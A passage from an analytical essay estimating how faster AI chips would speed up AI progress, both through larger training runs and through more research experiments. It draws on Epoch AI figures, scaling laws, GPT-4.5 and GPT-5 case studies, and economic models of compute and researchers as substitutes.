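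In most of the estimates, better methods and data still contribute more than better chips, which is good evidence that AI would keep improving for some time if chips stopped improving. It is weaker evidence that faster chips would not help, because gains in hardware and algorithmic efficiency multiply. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If chips' price-performance then grew by 100% a year instead of 49%, effective compute would grow about 20-fold, making its line on a logarithmic chart 11% steeper. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the same improvement in chips would make the line only 8% steeper, because chips would account for a smaller share of progress, but it would still multiply the yearly growth in effective compute by the same factor.

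### Buying more chips instead of waiting

A company with a fixed hardware budget would need about four years of chip improvements to increase its training compute fivefold. The leading companies have done so every year, mostly by spending more. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Earlier growth also came mostly from spending. Hernandez and Brown cite a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, when Moore's law alone would have produced about an eightfold increase. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion to $40 billion in those years.

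Money also pays for ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.3- or 2.4-fold a year. The paper pools four estimates of how fast efficiency is growing, focusing mainly on the cost of running models, and gets about 2.5-fold a year. These figures imply that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, though the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 5.7. Ideas get harder to find, so the pace depends on hiring. If companies stopped adding researchers, each doubling of past research would take longer than the last, and efficiency would improve more slowly.

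This history shows that companies didn't need unusually fast chip progress to scale up quickly, but they may not be able to continue without it. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would be followed in five years by one costing over $50 billion. If spending levels off before then, better chips will account for a much larger share of any further growth in compute. Better chips may also attract spending, since each dollar would buy more compute.

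### When training data runs short

Erdil and Besiroglu's equation shows how a shortage of data can make extra compute almost useless. It multiplies a compute term, σ(C), by a data term, σ(D), so if both are 0.9, accuracy is 81%. Unlimited compute would raise σ(C) to 1 and accuracy to 90%, but going higher would require more or better data. In their fit, newer methods made compute much more effective but did not clearly do the same for data. Extra compute also added little near the end of training for Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet. The last 28 of its 90 passes through the same photographs took nearly a third of the training compute and raised accuracy from 78.8% to 79.1%.

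Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. Bengio and colleagues report that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, from billions of data points to trillions. Five more years at that rate would multiply them by nearly 100, and people write new text far more slowly than that. The date when usable public text runs out depends little on how much there is. A supply ten times the size of the largest present dataset would last two and a half years, and one a hundred times the size would last five. These dates assume that developers' demand for text keeps growing at the same rate, which it may not.

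Developers can get more from the text they have by selecting it more carefully. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational pages. Companies also pay experts to write new material. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a training-data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. In its newsletter in early 2026, Epoch AI noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and said better data was a more likely cause than algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. This is perhaps the best recent evidence that data sets the pace.

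Synthetic data, which is generated by AI models, is another way round the shortage. Distillation is the simplest case, but it mainly helps smaller models catch up with the models whose outputs they learn from, and does much less to improve the best models. Reinforcement learning can go beyond existing examples, because the model learns from its own attempts. A company can keep generating new training data this way as long as it has suitable problems and a reliable way to check the answers.

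Both methods use compute to make up for missing text, so faster chips would ease the shortage. They would help most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In fields where only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one, a company would still have to wait for people to write and grade the material.

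## How much better chips buy through training

When developers have enough data, better chips can improve a model by increasing training compute. More compute lowers the model's prediction error, and a lower error usually comes with better test scores. Researchers have measured each of these effects, so they can estimate how much capability a given improvement in chips would add.

### Where the growth in training compute came from

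Epoch AI examined the models with the most training compute since 2018 and estimated how fast each of three factors grew.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply, so each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms. For speed per chip the natural logarithm is 0.34, and the three add up to 1.29, so faster chips account for 27% of the growth. Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, but the three rates multiply to only 3.6 because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Developers may also have kept their chips busier, but Epoch AI had utilization figures for only 22 models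 and left this factor out.

If chips had not become any faster and everything else had stayed the same, training compute would still have grown about threefold a year. But runs probably can't keep getting longer. A developer who wants to release a model on a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones. If chips and methods together improve at a logarithmic rate g, a run of length L delivers effective compute in proportion to

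L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. That makes g equal to 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, and the best length comes to 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's central estimate. Frontier runs have grown 1.4 times as long each year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, although the 90% range runs from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute could grow only through more chips or better ones.

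Faster hardware progress would shorten the longest worthwhile training run, since developers would gain more by waiting for the next chip. If price-performance grew by 122% a year, the best length for a run would be about six months. Each shorter run would lose some of the gain from better chips, though the developer could start the next one sooner.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

Some of the growth in speed per chip came from paying more for each chip. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

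The 49% yearly growth in price-performance comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales since 2023 and has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Earlier estimates were lower. *The Price of Progress* uses 30% a year, and the calculation of the longest useful run uses 35%. An older Epoch AI study found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years for graphics processors in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, or growth of about 33% and 40% a year.

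For one earlier measure, Epoch AI compared leading data-centre chips at their release prices and included each chip's share of the server's cost. The newer measure divides the total performance of all chips sold in a quarter by total spending on them, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. It leaves out the cost of servers. It also multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that using shorter, less precise numbers doesn't by itself raise the chip's measured performance.

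The period measured also matters. Chips bought in 2024 had 23% better price-performance than those bought in 2023, and those bought in 2025 were 91% better on the same measure than those bought in 2024. Three years of data with one large jump are weak evidence of a long-run trend. However, the 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 also works out to a little under 50% a year, so the period is probably not the whole explanation.

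Performance per dollar can also improve without new technology. Google's TPU v6e delivers over 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturers, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. Halving Nvidia's prices would give its customers as many operations per dollar as doubling the speed of its chips.

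Making chips ten times faster can give a developer more compute than making them ten times cheaper, even though both raise price-performance per chip tenfold. Suppose chips account for half the cost of a training cluster, and servers, networks and buildings account for the rest. If chips were ten times faster at the same price and power draw, the same budget could buy ten times the compute. If they were ten times cheaper instead, the cluster's cost would fall by only 45%, so the same budget would buy 1.8 times the compute.

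### From compute to prediction error

During pre-training, a language model reads text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 25% gives 1.39.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how the average error depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat it as the basic model of pre-training:

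L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited text. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes.

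Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so ten times the compute lets a developer make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times as large. If both exponents are 0.3, which is close to the published values, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible error (everything except E) by 0.71. Halving that error requires about 100 times the compute. With a fixed budget and chips that improve by 49% a year, that would take between eleven and twelve years.

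Each equal reduction in the reducible error takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. If the error starts at 1.0, lowering it to 0.8 takes 4.4 times the compute. Going from 0.8 to 0.6 takes another 6.8 times, and going from 0.6 to 0.4 another 15 times. If usable text runs out, D stops growing, and faster chips alone can't bring the reducible error below B/D^β.

### From prediction error to capability

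A lower prediction error matters only if it makes the model more useful, and the formula does not describe that relationship. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Below about 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, most models did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest competition questions in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose by about 17 points, although the results varied much more.

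The ECI also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues fitted such a line across many models and found that the index rises by about 6.5 points when compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points when it doubles. They express this as an elasticity of 6.5 by defining capability as e^ECI, so 1% more compute raises that quantity by about 6.5% and the index by about 0.065 points.

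This slope probably overstates what compute does by itself. Newer models tend to have more compute and better methods, so a line across models of different ages includes some of the effect of the methods. The slope that Ho and colleagues took from Meta's LLaMA families avoids most of this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so their average slope of 0.168 equals about 4 ECI points. The slopes for the three families range from about 3 to 5 points, so this lower estimate is also uncertain.

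The yearly totals also suggest that 6.5 is high. At that slope, fivefold yearly growth in the best models' training compute would account for 10.5 of the 14 points that the ECI record gains each year. The remaining 3.5 points would imply that algorithmic efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year, less than most estimates for language models. Alternatively, the best models' compute may have grown less than fivefold a year.

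### A worked example

The figures below, calculated from the two slopes, show how much capability better chips would add. They are not forecasts by Cunningham or Ho. They assume that better chips do not change developers' budgets, and that developers put all the savings into larger training runs and have enough data to use the extra compute.

| Change in price-performance | ECI gain at 6.5 points per log unit | ECI gain at 4 points per log unit |
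|---|---|---|
| One-time doubling | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| One-time tenfold gain | 15 points | 9 points |
| One-time hundredfold gain | 30 points | 18 points |
| 49% a year, the present trend | 2.6 points a year | 1.6 points a year |
| 122% a year | 5.2 points a year | 3.2 points a year |

The tenfold gain would add about 15 points (ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and 2.3 × 6.5 ≈ 15), or about 13 months of progress at 14 points a year. That would be a large improvement. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the index, a gain of about 13 points takes a model from 20% to 80% on a benchmark whose questions are similar in difficulty, while a benchmark with a wider range of difficulty requires about 35. A hundredfold gain would add only twice as much as a tenfold gain, or about two years of progress.

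Ordinary chip improvement multiplies performance by 1.49 a year, a natural logarithm of 0.40. On the higher slope, this contributes 2.6 points a year, somewhat less than a fifth of current progress. Doubling the rate of improvement means squaring the factor to 2.22, or growth of 122% a year. This would raise the yearly gain from 14 points to 16.6, making progress 19% faster, or 11% faster on the lower slope. The faster trend would need nearly six years to catch up with a one-time tenfold gain on top of the current trend.

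These figures hold even if budgets change, because the ECI rises with the logarithm of training compute, so growth in spending adds its own points to those from chips. The figures would be too low if better chips attracted more investment, and too high if companies kept some of the savings. They also assume that all the extra compute goes into training, but using some of it elsewhere would lower them less than proportionally. If only half the gain from chips ten times as good went into larger runs, training compute would rise 5.5-fold and the ECI by 11 points instead of 15. Developers could use the other half for experiments, which have a separate effect on research.

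The example also ignores scale-dependent improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, doubling compute doubles capability. Once A is larger, capability equals T², so doubling compute quadruples it, and better methods add nothing until compute catches up. In that situation, faster chips would be worth twice as much on a logarithmic scale. Some evidence points in this direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of pre-training has risen 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to grow. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that work well in small ones.

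### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Hoffmann's formula covers pre-training. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New reinforcement-learning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling pre-training compute costs an extra $400 million, while tripling post-training compute costs an extra $4 million.

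Epoch AI estimates that improved post-training methods let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of improved post-training match a model that would previously have cost $202 million. The estimate comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. It also leaves out the experiments developers needed to make the methods work.

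Post-training can't keep producing gains for so little extra compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and another tripling would then take as much additional compute as tripling pre-training. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that this growth could not continue for much more than a year. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues noted that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remained largely unpublished. Without published scaling laws, outsiders can't calculate how much a better chip adds through reinforcement learning, though they can for pre-training.

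Reasoning models also need more compute at inference. *The Price of Progress* measures how much of the improvement on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 accompanied higher spending on running the models. It compares how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose when the cost of running the benchmark stayed the same. Among models that offered the best accuracy for their price, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast at a fixed cost as it was overall. Spending mattered much less on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. This may be because reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming without making each answer more expensive.

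Among the seven models that set a new record for accuracy on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost made no difference to the rate of progress. But seven models are too few to separate the effect of spending from that of time, since both rose together. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if the same model thought for longer, because it is between different models, and more expensive models are often larger as well as slower to answer.

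If longer thinking causes much of the improvement, better chips can raise performance without a new training run, because the same money buys more reasoning per question. But demand for compute has grown much faster than chips have improved. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Longer answers also make reinforcement learning more expensive, since a model has to attempt many problems during training.

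### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a useful test of the worked example because it used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-4 scored 1.60, a difference of about 12 ECI points. The two slopes predict a difference of 9 and 15 points, so the result lies between them. The blogger tmychow reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Meta released eight Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024. Its methods probably changed little between them, so their scores show how performance rises with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicted.

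Nearly two years passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's methods must have improved in that time. Some of the 12-point gain therefore came from better methods, which suggests that ten times the compute added fewer than 12 points and that the lower slope is more realistic.

The extra compute also caused practical difficulties. No single cluster was large enough to train GPT-4.5, so OpenAI spread the training over several, as its chief system architect explains in a quote in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, a smaller model. According to Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was still worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

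GPT-5 came out about six months later. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and another such step would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI instead used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho's scale, about 13 ECI points more than GPT-4.5. On the two slopes, achieving that gain through compute alone would have required 8 to 28 times as much compute.

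According to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because that gave more improvement for the money. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and high-quality training problems to apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5, or to continue it on the smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. OpenAI was short of time because competitors were ahead in programming and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one.

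Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used more but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

These cases contradict the assumption that developers always put extra compute into larger training runs, but they are weaker evidence that extra compute would have been useless. Faster chips would have let OpenAI test its new post-training methods sooner and apply them to a larger model, though they would not have supplied all the training problems it lacked. OpenAI's spending on research compute also rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

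Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once it had learned to use post-training at that scale. That forecast is hard to check because developers have published little about training compute since 2024. If it was right, GPT-5's compute saving came from a temporary opportunity to improve a neglected part of training, and later models will again depend on how much compute their developers can afford.

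## How much better chips speed up AI research itself

Cheaper compute allows larger training runs, and it also lets researchers test more ideas, some of which lead to better methods. The effect on research is harder to measure than the effect on training, because discoveries don't follow a well-tested formula like Hoffmann's for prediction error. The effect on research depends on how large an experiment must be before researchers can trust its result, and on how much extra compute helps when the number of researchers stays the same.

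### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Epoch AI based these figures on reports of OpenAI's total compute costs and its own estimates of the cost of training the models released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The 90% includes rehearsals for final runs, which count as experiments. It also includes synthetic data, some of which probably went straight into released models, so the share for research in the narrow sense was somewhat below 90%.

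Like OpenAI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI, even though they can copy some of what larger companies have discovered. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar ratio for OLMo 3, a family of open models. About $4.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025 went on training models, but Epoch AI's figure doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

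If OpenAI had received ten times as much compute in 2024 and divided it in the same way, nine tenths of the extra would have gone into finding out what works. That would not necessarily have produced many more discoveries.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold because their effects overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens,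 and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

To look for it, they trained modern transformers, transformers with components from 2017, and LSTMs in a range of sizes, and fitted this curve to each family:

reducible error = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and α describes how fast the error falls as compute grows. α was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for the older ones and 0.067 for LSTMs. The newer components hardly affected the slope, but the change from LSTMs to transformers made it much steeper. On these curves, the transformer's efficiency advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, even a transformer with the old components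 and an outdated training recipe would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

The outdated recipe, from 2020, put most extra compute into larger models rather than more text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. This correction matters more in larger runs, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it added another 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. The two scale-dependent changes together make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain they can reconstruct.

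The reconstruction relies on a very long extrapolation. It extends to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 130,000 times as large as a run of 10¹⁷ FLOP, a size within the tested range. The transformers tested had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the error measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gave total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Changing the slope without holding the measured error in place gave gains from 17-fold to more than 2 million-fold. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning, since few people have studied how to scale them. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests, so the qualitative result is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

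A company that tests a new method on small models has the same problem, because it has to guess from a few cheap runs whether the method will still be better at a million times the compute. A small error in the estimated slope can be the difference between a large gain and none. Faster chips would let it test at larger sizes for the same money, so it would have to extrapolate less.

### How large the experiments have to be

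In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern by testing individual methods in models of about 50 million and 110 million weights. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared how much compute each needed to match an unmodified version.

| Method | Efficiency, smaller model | Efficiency, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
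| Rotary embeddings (tell the model where each token stands) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way of running the calculation on a graphics chip | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some of the others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They had expected the first three rows to help at any size and the last two to need scale. The last two improved in the larger model, though neither became better than leaving the method out. But the combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent methods fell by almost half, which doesn't fit the classification well. Multi-query attention is also meant to make models cheaper to run, and a test of prediction error doesn't measure that benefit. The experiment compared only two sizes, one about twice the other, so it only weakly supports the idea that important methods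 need a lot of compute.

The history of the transformer is better evidence, though it is mixed. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by a member of the same team, concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and puts their share of past efficiency gains at perhaps 99%. Yet by the team's figures, the two transformers in the original 2017 paper took only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. A single 10¹⁵ FLOP/s chip running at 40% of that speed could repeat the larger run in about 16 hours. At that size, the transformer already needed 20 to 50 times less compute than its rivals. Researchers therefore could discover it with runs far smaller than today's largest, although they needed large runs to get its full benefit. The training figures also exclude the compute used on failed designs that came before it.

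The transformer may be a poor guide to the advances that remain. A method that beats its rivals twentyfold is easy to recognise in a small test, but a 20% saving can be hard to tell from random variation. Some methods don't help small models. One AI researcher told the research organisation Forethought that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company looking for such methods has to test them on models above a certain size, and cheaper compute would let it afford more of these tests.

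### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if each is of little use alone. Economists often describe the range between these cases with this formula, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K is compute and L is the work of researchers, human or artificial. The weight α describes how much each input matters at the start. If ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and increasing only one eventually stops helping. Forethought uses the formula to estimate how fast research could go with unlimited researchers and fixed compute. With equal weights, the results are the same for unlimited compute and a fixed number of researchers,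 which is the case that matters for faster chips.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the compute | Pace with 100 times the compute | Pace with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

A tenfold gain in compute makes research between 1.8 and 3.2 times as fast, depending on the value of ρ. That value matters far more for a hundredfold gain. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, with American manufacturing at about −0.4.

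When ρ is negative, cutting compute also slows research by more than the same proportional increase speeds it up. At ρ = −0.4, a fifth of the compute slows research by a factor of 2.5, while five times as much speeds it up by a factor of 2.0. A participant in an online discussion of Sanderson's study guessed that, with the same human researchers, a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast, which implies an elasticity of about 0.43. If AI systems did all the research, the participant guessed that progress would slow by a factor of about 3.5, since fewer chips would also mean fewer artificial researchers.

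In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure ρ for AI research. Their method relies on changes in the relative price of compute and researchers. If companies respond by using much more of whichever input has become cheaper, the two are probably substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as training runs grow.

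The effect of faster chips on research depends on whether useful experiments must grow with training runs, which is uncertain. Suppose a useful experiment has to use 1% of the compute of the next training run. If chips become ten times faster and a company makes its training run ten times larger, each experiment also becomes ten times larger, and the company can run no more of them than before. Faster chips would then improve the model it trains without speeding up its research. If experiments can stay the same size, the company can run ten times as many.

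Companies could settle much of this by giving their research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and staff and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but say it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour. A survey would be cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

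DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, found ways to save training compute. The final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, as Sanderson and colleagues report, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on faster chips and did no better. DeepSeek is sometimes cited as proof that good engineers can do without compute, but these figures cover only final runs and don't show how much compute its engineers used in experiments to find those savings.

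### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company gained 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, while compute for experiments kept growing as usual. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main obstacle. One said that experiments already had to queue for compute.

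If the pace of research were a power of the amount of labour, these guesses would imply a labour elasticity between 0.10 and 0.44, because 900^0.10 is about 2 and 900^0.44 is about 20. If doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace, compute would have an elasticity between 0.56 and 0.90, which is higher than the 0.43 from the online discussion. But five people from the interviewers' professional network are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, and they were guessing about a situation far outside their experience.

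The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI systems wrote much of the code at these companies. The researchers said that coding time limited small experiments more than compute did. Faster coding should therefore have made compute scarcer, since researchers can now prepare more experiments. AI assistants also use compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

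Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks a shortage of compute would matter only late in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without extra hardware. If ρ is −0.4, research can never exceed about six times its current speed, however many brilliant AI researchers are added, and Davidson finds that limit implausibly low. Such researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early, and work on improvements that need little compute, such as better software for using existing models. The economic estimates of ρ come from factories that added ordinary workers, usually over short periods, while firms with more time can reorganise production around whatever they have most of. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

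He argues that experiments don't need to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. The largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal a method that works only at scale. The number of researchers has also grown a great deal over that decade, so progress may have continued at the same pace only because more people were working on it.

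Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, fixed compute would hardly slow progress until AI labour had grown by around five orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective compute by 100,000 in less than a year.

His argument for a ρ close to zero also implies that extra compute keeps helping for a long time when the number of researchers is fixed, though people usually take it as a reason to think that hardware matters less. With equal weights and a ρ of zero, a hundredfold gain in compute would make research ten times as fast, whereas at −0.4 it would be about four times as fast. Some of his reasons, such as the possibility of smarter researchers, apply only to labour, so the argument doesn't carry over fully to compute.

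Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by the research institute METR that tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors need about $2,500 of work for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars on computing. Cheaper compute would have lowered the cost of those early gains, but probably would not have taken the agents much further. The result comes from a single run on one narrow task.

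### From more experiments to faster growth

To turn all this into a rate of progress, Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. In a simple form, leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

where A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, which combines researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI assistants. λ describes how much faster discoveries come when effort rises, and β how much harder they become as methods improve. If β is 0.5 and methods are already four times as efficient as before, the same effort produces only half the growth.

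For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. Writing g for logarithmic growth per year, λ × g_R must equal β × g_A, and therefore

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. Effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, each weighted by its share of research spending:

g_R = (salary share × growth in researchers) + (compute share × growth in research compute)

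The weights are valid if companies spend sensibly. Suppose a company spends two thirds of its budget on compute and one third on salaries. If an extra dollar of compute added more research than an extra dollar of salaries, the company would move money into compute until both added the same amount. At that point 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more researchers, so it must add twice as much research effort. If a company can't buy all the chips it wants, the share it spends on compute will understate the value of extra compute.

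Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. They base the figure for research effort on staff growth at leading companies, estimated at twofold to threefold a year, and on growth in the world's stock of AI chips, which is about 3.3-fold a year. The return to research is then ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. That agrees with Tadepalli's estimate that each doubling of past research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, which implies a return of about 1.1, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.5.

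The spending shares are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would leave roughly two thirds for compute. Anthropic's accounts for 2025 imply a rough lower limit of 42% for compute. Training made up that share of all its expenses, and compute's share of research spending would have been the same even if all the remaining expenses had been for research staff.

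In this model, a one-time improvement in chips raises the growth rate only temporarily. If compute has a two-thirds share, a tenfold gain in compute multiplies research effort by 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. Discoveries come faster at first, but each one makes the next harder, so the growth rate falls back to its earlier level. With a return of 1, algorithmic efficiency ends up about 4.6 times what it would otherwise have been.

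The length of the burst depends on λ and β separately, and nobody has good separate estimates of them. If both are 0.5 and efficiency was growing threefold a year, research starts out about 2.2 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the eventual gain comes within one year, three quarters within two and nearly all within five. If both are 1, research starts out 4.6 times as fast and 80% of the gain comes in the first year.

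### The complete example

We can add these results to the effect of better chips on training, using the slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit increase in the log of effective compute.

| Change in price-performance | Through better methods | Through larger training runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time tenfold gain | 10 points, after several years | 15 points | 25 points |
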